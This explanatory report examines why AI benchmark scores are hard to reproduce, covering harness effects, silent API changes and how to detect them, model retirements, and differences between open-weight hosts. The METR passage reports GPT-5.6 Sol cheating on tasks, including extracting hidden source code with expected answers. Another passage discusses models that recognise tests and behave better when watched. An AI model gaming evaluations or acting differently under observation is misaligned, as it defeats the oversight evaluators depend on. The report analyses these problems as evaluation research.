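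The local models were also much smaller than most of the hosted ones, at 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the gap could reflect the kind of model as well as where it runs. To separate the two, Rover and colleagues ran the same Llama 3 weights on their own machine and through Together AI, a hosting company. They concluded that the complexity of large production systems causes the gap, not cloud hosting itself.

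The hosted average combines very different services. DeepSeek's model gave identical output on 80% of the extractions. Perplexity's did so on 1% to 10%, but it searches the web for each request, so its input may have changed between runs. The abstract refers to fixed seeds, yet the requests to Anthropic, DeepSeek and Perplexity contained none. The GPT-4 data are also limited. The researchers ran out of quota after eight fixed-seed summaries, and the supplement reports GPT-4 match rates for conditions in which its own table lists no GPT-4 runs. The preprint is decent evidence that hosted models often change their wording, but the 22.1% is not a general rate and does not mean that 78% of benchmark results would fail a rerun.

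Scores depend on a model's final answers, which vary much less between runs than its wording does. *LLM Stability* (2024) compared five reruns of the same tests and found that the models' raw text was rarely identical, while their final answers agreed far more often, though rarely in every case. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* repeated a 41-item test three times on a local machine with everything held fixed, and one or two answers flipped each time.

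### Rerunning published studies

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 papers from two leading software-engineering conferences in 2024. They tried to reproduce 18 that used OpenAI models and had published their code and data. Only five were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of those five and failed to reproduce the other three.

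Most of the problems had little to do with language models. Files were missing, the authors had not recorded which versions of other software they used, or the code contained errors. The only cause specific to commercial models was that OpenAI had withdrawn some of them. ACM's badges were not much help in finding usable code. About a year after the review, half of the papers with a "reusable" badge did not meet its requirements, and may never have met them.

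For the five studies that ran, Angermeir and colleagues repeated each experiment up to 30 times, spending at most $500 per study. They then checked whether the published number fell inside the range containing 95% of their own results. One paper had reported that GPT-4 correctly translated 79.9% of a set of Python programs into other languages. In 15 reruns, 95% of the results fell between 45.6% and 55.3%.

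A gap of more than 20 points is far too large to be prediction noise, but it doesn't show that the original authors were dishonest. They had not said which version of GPT-4 they used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick one. Angermeir's team also had to rebuild the software that ran the translated programs. Either difference might explain the gap. The team did not ask the original authors for help because it wanted an independent check. That is a sensible way to test whether the published material is sufficient, but it leaves the cause of the gap unknown.

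In another of the five studies, GPT-3.5 was used to find security flaws in code. In 30 reruns with one prompt, accuracy stayed between 50% and about 54%, but precision, the share of the model's warnings that were correct, ranged from 50% to 82%. The published precision of 75.2% fell within that range, so it counts as reproduced, but this is weak evidence because almost any plausible figure would have fallen within so wide a range.

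Five studies from one field, all using OpenAI models, show that a paper can name its model, publish its code and earn a badge without giving enough information for someone else to repeat the work. The sample is too small and narrow to establish how often AI results fail.

### The harness can matter more than chance

The harness and the limits set on a model can change a score much more than chance does. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs to fix, changing only the harness altered GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model, by up to 15. Even if the result of every task could change from run to run, chance would rarely make two runs differ by more than about six points.

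Less visible settings have similar effects. Epoch AI found that the larger version of gpt-oss needs a budget of more than 32,000 tokens to finish GPQA-Diamond properly, and some hosting companies allow fewer. A model that runs out of tokens in the middle of its reasoning fails a question it might have solved. Evaluators also have to decide how to handle server errors. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it counted persistent errors as wrong answers because it also wanted to measure reliability. For its public scores, it normally makes sure that no errors remain. Both rules suit their purpose, but they produce different scores for the same model.

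Some runs leave out part of the test. OpenAI ran two of its models on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on the full set could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%.

The clearest recent case of a harness effect is GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The score reflects how many actions a model needs compared with people, who can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports results from two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, on games that are not public.

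| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories into summaries. With that memory, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none, far above its best result in the Standard harness.

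OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out each game again at every move. When OpenAI's staff kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

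OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its products use, because these match what customers get. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that every company's model faces the same minimal conditions, and it believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to cope with them. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with rival models, while the 99.9% is a better estimate of what a developer can achieve with Astra and OpenAI's own memory tools. ARC Prize now publishes both, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains what each harness does.

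Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site made the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. Other models may gain from better harnesses too. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, claims that its harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%, but that is a vendor's figure for its own product.

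The Next Web also describes a Fortune report that OpenAI changed five published scores after Astra's launch. Astra's hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. That is true, and the worked example gives noise of about that size. Noise explains why two runs differ, but someone still has to replace a published score, and readers need to know whether the new figure comes from another run, another setting or a correction.

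### One set of runs, three time horizons

Even after the runs are over, evaluators can disagree about what counts as success. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time. Evaluators estimate it by giving the model tasks of different lengths, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

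Sol cheated in more of METR's tasks than any public model that METR had tested with the same harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

- Counting the cheating attempts as failures gives about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
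- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

None of these rules is clearly correct. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding these attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, which is why the interval is so wide.

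METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It normally counts cheating as failure, so 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with its estimates for other models. Even that figure depends on how well METR detects cheating and, METR believes, on how it words the prompts and tasks. A headline giving only one of these figures would have misled readers about how much METR knew, even if it reported the calculation accurately. Repeating the test more often would narrow the intervals but would not settle how to count cheating.

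### Reproducible results that mislead

Even if a developer removes every source of variation by fixing the harness and scoring rule and running the model in FP32, so that the score is exactly the same each time, that score could still be a poor guide to the model's ability. On a contest with 30 problems, a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of about nine points if the problems are treated as a sample of contest mathematics in general. Making the runs identical doesn't reduce this error, because the model is still tested on the same 30 problems.

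Faults in a test also repeat from run to run. An agent that can search the web during a test may find the original dataset, as Epoch AI warns, and may find it again on every rerun. A bug that lets a model read the answers may also affect every run. Averaging a hundred such runs makes the score look more precise but does not correct the error.

A harder problem arises if a model recognizes that it is being tested. It might refuse every dangerous request in a safety test because it has noticed signs of an evaluation, such as an invented company or an unusually tidy set of files. An outside team or a government laboratory using the same files would get the same perfect result and could honestly report that they had reproduced it, but the model might still comply when a real customer made the request.

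METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's frequent cheating suggests that it was not hiding much, and METR's observation does not show that Sol behaved better because it noticed the tests. METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehavior was fairly open and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks testing a model before release cannot rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

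## What can an outsider check about a closed model?

An outsider with API access to a closed model can rerun a public test by writing a script and paying for the tokens, and may have a score the same day. If the developer claims that the model solves 80% of the test, the rerun checks that claim only if the API serves the same model that earned the 80%. The outsider usually has only the developer's word that it does.

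### Reaching the model that earned the score

Outsiders cannot carry out a check that requires using a closed model if the lab does not sell access to it. When OpenAI published its 722 mathematical manuscripts, for example, nobody could buy access to the model that wrote them.

Developers sell other models only to approved customers. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for "approved defenders" who look for security flaws in systems they have permission to test. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI added in November, requires Daybreak setup before the first request. There are good reasons not to sell hacking tools to everyone, but a skeptic presumably needs OpenAI's approval to test a claim about this model's skill, which moves the claim from level 2 to level 3.

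A company's app and its API can also offer different models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, but kept it available through the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Someone who types test questions into the chat window may therefore be testing a different model from the one in the claim.

Even if X is on sale under the right name, it may run behind safeguards that the tested version lacked. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026), a preprint about how long audits of hosted models stay valid, reports that Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service on July 1, 2026, after nearly three weeks offline, with the same weights and a new safety filter. A filter like this can change a score even when the model stays the same. If it blocked 10 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions that the model would have answered correctly, the score would fall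 by five points, more than it usually varies by chance between two runs. The skeptic should therefore count refusals separately from wrong answers.

The developer may also have used settings that customers cannot choose. Facchini wanted to run models from five companies under the same conditions, but Claude Fable 5.1 accepted no temperature setting and Gemini 3.7 Flash had reasoning that could not be switched off. Some services hide the reasoning and return only the answer. The skeptic can still mark the answer, but has less evidence of whether X worked it out or reproduced it from its training data.

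### The same name a year later

A model alias points to whichever version the provider currently prefers, while a dated name is meant to stay with one version. A skeptic should use the dated name, though other parts of the system can still change. Anthropic promises that its fixed names will keep the same model, but the promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can alter a model's output.

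Requests that use the same model name can also start going to a different model. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. It announced this in a changelog, but programs using the old name kept running without an error, so a skeptic who had not read the changelog would have tested the wrong model.

Some changes are accidental. In 2025, bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse for weeks before anyone detected them. At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who ran a benchmark on that model in those weeks may have gotten scores that reflected the bugs as well as the model.

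Facchini tested whether a model with a date in its name still gave the same results after a year. Each model played a venture-capital investor who read a startup pitch and a founder's profile and decided how much to invest. The founders differed only in name, gender and university. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, Facchini sent the same 5,400 requests to gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, with byte-identical prompts.

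Both times the model gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the average advantage fell from about €17,000 to €13,000. A preference for French names over White American ones disappeared. When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the elite advantage had barely changed, so the drop over the year is probably not just the usual variation between runs. Across the study's nine effects, chance alone would produce a difference this large between the two years about once in 200 tries.

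This is fairly good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what. No single effect passed the study's strictest test. Facchini's 2025 logs also did not record which model the server reported running, so only the old code shows that the first answers came from GPT-4.1.

A stable total can hide changes too. X could get better at chemistry and worse at physics and still score 80%. For this reason, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that companies compare results category by category before they accept an update.

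### How to detect a silent change

The simplest method is to save a fixed set of prompts with the model's answers, then send the prompts again later. Hosted models rarely give exactly the same answer twice, so an outsider has to collect many answers on each date and test whether the two sets differ by more than chance. This gets expensive. A project called DailyBench ran a benchmark on five hosted models four times a day, at $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days.

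Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a much cheaper way. Some APIs report the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave its leading candidates for each token. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen token. The method has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the leading candidates.
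2. Repeat this to build up an earlier and a later set of responses. The individual values fluctuate, so average them for each token within each set.
3. Calculate how far each token's average moved between the two sets, ignoring the direction, and take the mean of these distances.
4. Mix all the responses together, split them at random into two groups and calculate the same number. Repeat this many times. If random splits almost never produce a distance as large as the real one, something has changed.

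A prompt as uninformative as "x" can reveal that a model has changed, because most changes, such as further training, affect nearly all its weights and so shift its output probabilities on any prompt. The researchers tested this on small open-weight models that they had altered themselves, and could detect as little as one step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for the two other methods in their comparison.

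Most services, however, do not return log probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach (each being one model served by one provider) returned them. The 2026 paper therefore describes a second method that needs only the output text. It uses "border inputs", prompts for which the model's top two candidates for the next token are almost equally likely.

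A model gives each candidate token a score z and picks it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. Two tokens that tie for the top score are equally likely at any temperature. If a small update raises one of those scores by 0.05, the odds at a temperature of 1 become e^0.05 to 1, or about 51 to 49, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.01 they become e^5 to 1, or about 148 to 1, so the model almost always picks the token whose score rose.

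The researchers find border inputs by sending many short random prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. Later they resend five of these prompts, again three times each. If nothing has changed and each prompt still has two equally likely answers, the three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time. All five prompts will get matching answers in only about one check in 1,000, so that result suggests a change.

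Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched. They could not run the method on two others, which served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models through Amazon, because the service hid the reasoning, including the first token.

### What Chauvin's monitoring found

The 2025 team used log probabilities to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each hour they compared two neighboring windows of 24 responses. They reported a change only if the distance between the windows was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. This rule avoids false alarms but can miss small shifts.

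| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models that companies host for their customers. OpenAI's own endpoints showed none. That is reassuring, but zero changes in 6.9 years of tracking would not be very surprising even if each endpoint changed about 0.4 times a year. It also does not contradict Facchini's result for GPT-4.1, because the second test in that study came in September 2026, long after this monitoring, and the change may have been too small for the 12-deviation rule to detect.

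The changes are "suspected" because the providers did not confirm them. The researchers asked four companies about earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin and colleagues used border inputs to check 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. The study covered mostly cheap endpoints, so its result of eight in 53 does not reliably indicate how often expensive closed models change. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year.

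Neither method identifies the cause of a change or its effect on a score. One step of extra training can set off the alarm without changing X's 80%. The skeptic can use the alarm to decide when to pay for a full rerun. A provider could also cheat by recognizing the probe and always answering it the same way, though the researchers point out that this might create inconsistencies elsewhere and, if discovered, would look worse than an undisclosed update.

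Chauvin says in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that small changes are acceptable if providers disclose them. He also wants providers to return log probabilities, at least for open-weight and older models, where there is little risk of rivals using them to copy a valuable secret. Both requests seem reasonable, and disclosure would make much of this testing unnecessary.

### After a model is retired

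Detection methods work only while the model is still available to query. Facchini tested four models in September 2025. By June 2026, Google and Mistral had each retired one, and Together AI had removed a third, DeepSeek-V3.1, from the service Facchini used. The fourth, GPT-4.1, is due to be withdrawn on January 14, 2027.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for less. It gave only three months' notice of GPT-4.1's shutdown on October 14, 2026, and Facchini found no stated reason for the shorter period. Mistral also gave three months' notice despite a six-month policy. Anthropic promises 60 days, but in its documentation rather than its commercial terms, and Google states no minimum for its stable models. Facchini gathered these policies and no second person checked the classification, but OpenAI's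 own list of shutdown dates confirms the GPT-4.1 case.

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and will shut it down on December 11, 2026, 16 months later. Academic papers can easily take that long from first experiment to publication, so by the time readers learn of a result, they may no longer be able to rerun it. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI also scheduled GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Angermeir's team used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to try to reproduce software-engineering papers, and would now struggle to repeat those attempts.

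An old script may not make it obvious that the model it calls has been retired. Kim studied thousands of code changes that programmers made when a model retired, and estimates that 82% came after the shutdown date. In about 8% of the genuine cases, the program had been masking the failure. One app for identifying dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A benchmark script with similar error handling could record a retired model as getting every question wrong.

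Outsiders may still be able to use some retired models. OpenAI says developers can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model is shut down, though a skeptic with a small budget probably couldn't afford it. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its retired models for as long as the company exists, so a result could be rerun later if Anthropic agreed to it.

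### Should papers come with a test for drift?

The position paper *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, published for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, proposes a rule for research that depends on hosted models. If a paper's main claims rely on such a model, the conference should require a small "drift-audit artifact" with three parts:

- A few probes of behavior that ought to stay constant, such as whether the model returns data in the requested format, calls a tool correctly or refuses a certain request.
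- A machine-readable record of where the results came from.
- A script that anyone can rerun at limited cost to see whether the model's behavior has changed since publication.

The paper also asks providers to version their models' behavior and to publish changelogs that software can read.

Such an artifact can detect a change but cannot bring the old model back. As Kim puts it, a retired model "cannot be pinned and kept." Once X is retired, the script can only return an error, and the skeptic cannot find out whether X really scored 80%.

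The objection is correct, but the artifact still helps while the model is available. Suppose the skeptic's rerun gives 65%. If the probes show that X now behaves differently, the low score is weak evidence against the original claim. If they show no change, the skeptic has more reason to suspect the developer's harness or its honesty. A handful of probes can miss a change that affects the benchmark, so matching results don't prove that X is unchanged. Still, the check takes little effort, and conferences could reasonably require the artifact along with an archive of the model's answers, which would remain available after the model is withdrawn.

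### Testing without an invitation

To check an ordinary benchmark, the skeptic usually needs only a paid account, as long as the company accepts customers from the skeptic's country. Facchini made 248,400 calls under the providers' published terms. Tests of a model's safeguards are riskier. To check whether X refuses to write malware, the skeptic has to ask for malware, which looks the same as misuse to the company. The company can close the account and end the test. A skeptic who has broken the terms of service may also fear a lawsuit.

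Testers can lose access even if they break no rules. Facchini's review found that Anthropic's commercial terms allow termination without cause on 30 days' notice and that Google may discontinue any API without liability.

Software security has dealt with a similar problem by developing legal protections and reporting procedures for people who look for flaws in good faith. In 2024, scholars called for "safe harbors" for AI evaluators, which would protect good-faith testers from being sued or losing their accounts. Many speakers at a workshop in October 2024 supported the idea, according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog. One of them, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that professional security testers have rules about whom to tell about a flaw and when, but that for flaws in AI models he simply wrote a paper and posted it online.

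A safe harbor would remove a real deterrent with little burden on honest companies, but it would not give testers access to unreleased models. Somebody would also have to decide who is acting in good faith, and if the developer decides alone, its harshest critics may get the least protection.

OpenAI's Daybreak program, by contrast, covers approved defenders doing explicitly authorized work, so testers need permission first. Evaluators invited by a lab also depend on its permission. Neither arrangement protects a skeptic who has not asked the company for permission or has been refused.

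### What closed access is still good for

*Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, a comment in *Nature Reviews Psychology* by McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), argues that psychologists should prioritize open models and standardize how they report using any model. This is good advice for a study that can use any language model, for instance to sort survey answers into categories. It does not help researchers whose question is about a closed product. To find out how good ChatGPT's medical advice is, for example, they have to test ChatGPT itself, including its filters and hidden instructions.

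APIs let outsiders run such tests cheaply on many models. In October 2026 Facchini sent 194,400 requests to six models from five companies in two days, without owning the hardware to run any of them. Over the whole study, all 16 runs of the original pitch showed a preference for founders from elite universities, although its size varied by model and year. Several of the models in which Facchini found the bias are no longer available, but the finding that these products share it still stands. A precise figure for one model would have been much harder to defend a year later.

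Choosing an open-weight model is not enough to get the stability that McLoughlin and colleagues want. Most of the changes that Chauvin's team suspected in 2025 were to open-weight models on other companies' servers. Researchers who need the same model next year have to keep a copy of the weights and find a way to run it.

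## Does publishing a model's weights make its claims checkable?

Publishing the weights lets outsiders check most claims about how the released model behaves. It helps much less with claims about how the developer made the model. A published score may also come from a version the developer never released.

A developer cannot alter or take back a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. Two people can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing checksums, which are short fingerprints calculated from a file's contents. Researchers had no such copy of Codex, a closed model that wrote computer code. OpenAI released Codex in August 2021, and Blankvoort (2026) reports in *The benefits of open-source AI* that nearly a hundred papers relied on it by March 2023, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue the model. By contrast, when Together AI stopped serving DeepSeek-V3.1,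 one of the models in Facchini's study of investors, anyone who had downloaded the weights could still run them.

The skeptic also controls every setting, including temperature, token limit, batch size and number format, and can therefore remove nearly all the variation between runs, as Yuan and colleagues did by switching to FP32. The developer cannot add a safety filter or close the skeptic's account. This is why CAISI could test Chinese open-weight models on its own machines.

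With the weights, a skeptic can also inspect the model's internal calculations. The skeptic can read the probability of every possible next token, which most APIs withhold. If a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous skill, the skeptic can train away the model's refusals and test whether they were hiding the skill. Researchers can also look for internal signs that a model recognizes a test, suppress those signs, and see whether the model behaves differently.

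### How big is "anyone"?

A small open-weight model runs on a good laptop, but the strongest ones are far larger. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters, according to NVIDIA's *moonshotai kimi k2 instruct*. They take up 2,000 GB of memory at 16 bits (two bytes) each, 1,000 GB at 8 bits, and 500 GB at 4 bits. The model uses only a small part of its weights for each token, but all of them have to be in memory, along with working space for the text it is processing. An NVIDIA B200, a current data-center chip, has roughly 180 GB, so the 8-bit version needs a server with eight of them.

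Few people own such a server, but many companies rent them out. *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998* (Vergnes, 2026) describes renting eight B200s for 43 hours, which works out at $2.90 per chip per hour, or about $23 an hour for all eight. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that its full set of checks for Kimi K2.6, a later version, took about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. At $2.90 per chip per hour, 15 hours would cost about $350 on eight chips and $700 on 16.

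This estimate is rough because it relies on one person's rental price and one company's tests. A skeptic would also pay for failed attempts, and testing agents requires a sealed environment for running programs. Still, a university department or a newspaper could find the perhaps $1,000 and the skill needed to run a model across eight chips, though most individual readers could not.

*Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out that many people use large open-weight models through a hosting company. They have to trust that the host is running the weights properly.

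### The same weights on different servers

Hosts often save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits. They also write their own serving software, and sometimes it has bugs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to detect such differences from the output text alone:

1. Pick about 25 prompts and collect around ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the weights, and as many from the host.
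2. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token.
3. Average these counts for pairs within the trusted sample (a), pairs within the host's sample (b) and mixed pairs (c), and calculate a + b − 2c. If both run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the result close to zero. If answers from the same source share 20 tokens on average but mixed pairs share only 15, the result is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10.
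4. Draw pairs of samples from the trusted copy alone, many times, to see how large the result gets by chance. Flag the host if its result is larger than 95% of these.

The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations with models that the researchers quantized or watermarked themselves. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a change that usually matters little. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have.

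A difference in wording does not necessarily mean worse answers. *DiFR* (2025), which compared four hosts of a small Llama model, notes that a harmless choice of chat template (the format that marks who is speaking) can also cause a difference. On hosted DeepSeek models, *Ventor-QTest* found little connection between how far a host departed from the reference and the host's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond.

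Moonshot tested something with more obvious consequences. An agent uses tools by writing a request in a strict format, and if one field is missing the request fails. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sent 4,000 requests to each host, then measured how many of the resulting tool calls were well formed and how closely the host agreed with Moonshot's own API about when to call a tool. These are some of its results from November 15, 2025:

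| Where Kimi K2 ran | Well-formed tool calls | Agreement with Moonshot's API |
|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM (open-source serving software) | 76.0% | at least 80% |
| Together AI | 72.0% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 84.5% | 50.6% |

Moonshot's API agreed with itself only 84% of the time on average, so 100% agreement is not a realistic target. Moonshot set 80% as the acceptable minimum, and Groq and Nebius fell below it.

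A host could score low without cutting corners. Moonshot's API silently corrected the labels of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model, and hosts that had only the weights did not know to make these corrections. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises users to download versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, so some of the problem came from the files published with the weights. Moonshot also competes with these hosts for customers and used its own service as the standard. But it published the code and half of the test requests, so a host that disputes its result can rerun much of the test.

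Other measurements show that a benchmark score can depend heavily on the choice of host. When Epoch AI ran GPQA-Diamond on GLM-4.6, another Chinese model, through 15 hosts, the scores ranged from about 80% to below 40%, according to The Decoder. Some hosts cut answers short, enforced lower token limits than they advertised or passed on the wrong settings. Newer models tended to fare worse than established ones, which is a problem because skeptics are most likely to test a model just after its release.

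Providers serving the same open-weight model still got different scores in 2026. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reprints scores that the gateway OpenRouter measured for 32 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's own service came first on both tests, with 90% on GPQA-Diamond and 81% on a tool-use test. Of the other 31 providers, 27 scored between 84% and 90% on GPQA-Diamond, and four scored between 70% and 76%. DigitalOcean, one of those four, scored only 58% on the tool-use test.

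Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published on November 9, compares hosts with a copy of the official weights that the testing company runs itself. For an outside skeptic, this is a better reference than the developer's API because it does not depend on the developer's private software. Of 103 endpoints for six open-weight models, 24 scored significantly below the reference on a mix of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. Some of the other 79 may also be less accurate than the reference, since the margin of error on the overall score averaged 4.3 points. The drop from 11 in 31 to 24 in 103 does not show that hosting has improved since 2024, because Gao and colleagues tested for any change in the output and Artificial Analysis tested only for lost accuracy.

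If a skeptic reruns a test through a cheap host and gets 40% instead of 80%, the first thing to check is the host. Trying a second host costs little and would often show whether the first one caused the low score. If the score stays low, renting a server is worth the money.

### When another version earned the score

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1,417 on LMArena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. That put Maverick second on the leaderboard. Meta's announcement disclosed that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had not released. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model to appeal to human voters. A few days later LMArena added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

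Publishing the weights helped expose the gap, because LMArena could run the released model without asking Meta for access. But nobody outside Meta could rerun the version that earned the 1,417, and its weights would not have shown how many versions Meta had tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on LMArena before the launch. The best of 27 scores will usually overstate a model's quality, even if all 27 variants are equally good.

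A model's test results may not apply to the compressed version people use. Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that an evaluation holds only for the exact build tested, while nearly every widely used model is a compressed build. In Ferrara's tests, compressed models still refused harmful requests and passed multiple-choice tests for stereotyping, but produced stereotypes in about a quarter of their answers to open-ended questions. Whether heavier compression made this worse depended on which model did the grading, so the result is weak evidence that compression causes bias. Ferrara also found that labels such as "4-bit" understated how far developers had compressed a build, by a factor of three to 14. A developer could fix most of this by publishing a checksum of the tested file next to each score.

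### What did DeepSeek spend?

Outsiders can learn little from a model's weights about the cost of producing them. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeek-V3, with a technical report that gave a training cost of $5.576 million. Many news stories the following month wrongly treated this as the price of catching up with American companies.

DeepSeek's report says that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of H800 chip time, and calculates the cost at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That cost covers the final training run, from pretraining (in which the model learns from a huge body of text) to the finishing stages. It excludes earlier research and test runs, as the report says, and also salaries and the purchase of chips. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a figure of $294,000 for R1, its reasoning model, in material accompanying an article in *Nature*.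 This covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

Outsiders can check whether the V3 figures fit together. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, which anyone can confirm from the published model, and DeepSeek says it pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

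DeepSeek attributes 2.664 million of the chip-hours to pretraining. Each chip would therefore have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second, or 35% of an H800's rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic. A well-run cluster can achieve that, so the claim is believable.

The calculation can't rule out a false claim, because the number of tokens also comes from DeepSeek. The weights do not record how many tokens the model saw, how many runs failed or which chips did the work, and peer reviewers do not normally inspect a company's invoices. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history. Outsiders can't verify that estimate either, and it does not contradict the $5.576 million, because a company can use the same chips for many projects. The cost of V3 remains at level 4, even though anyone who can host the model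 can check its test scores.

### Open weights and open training

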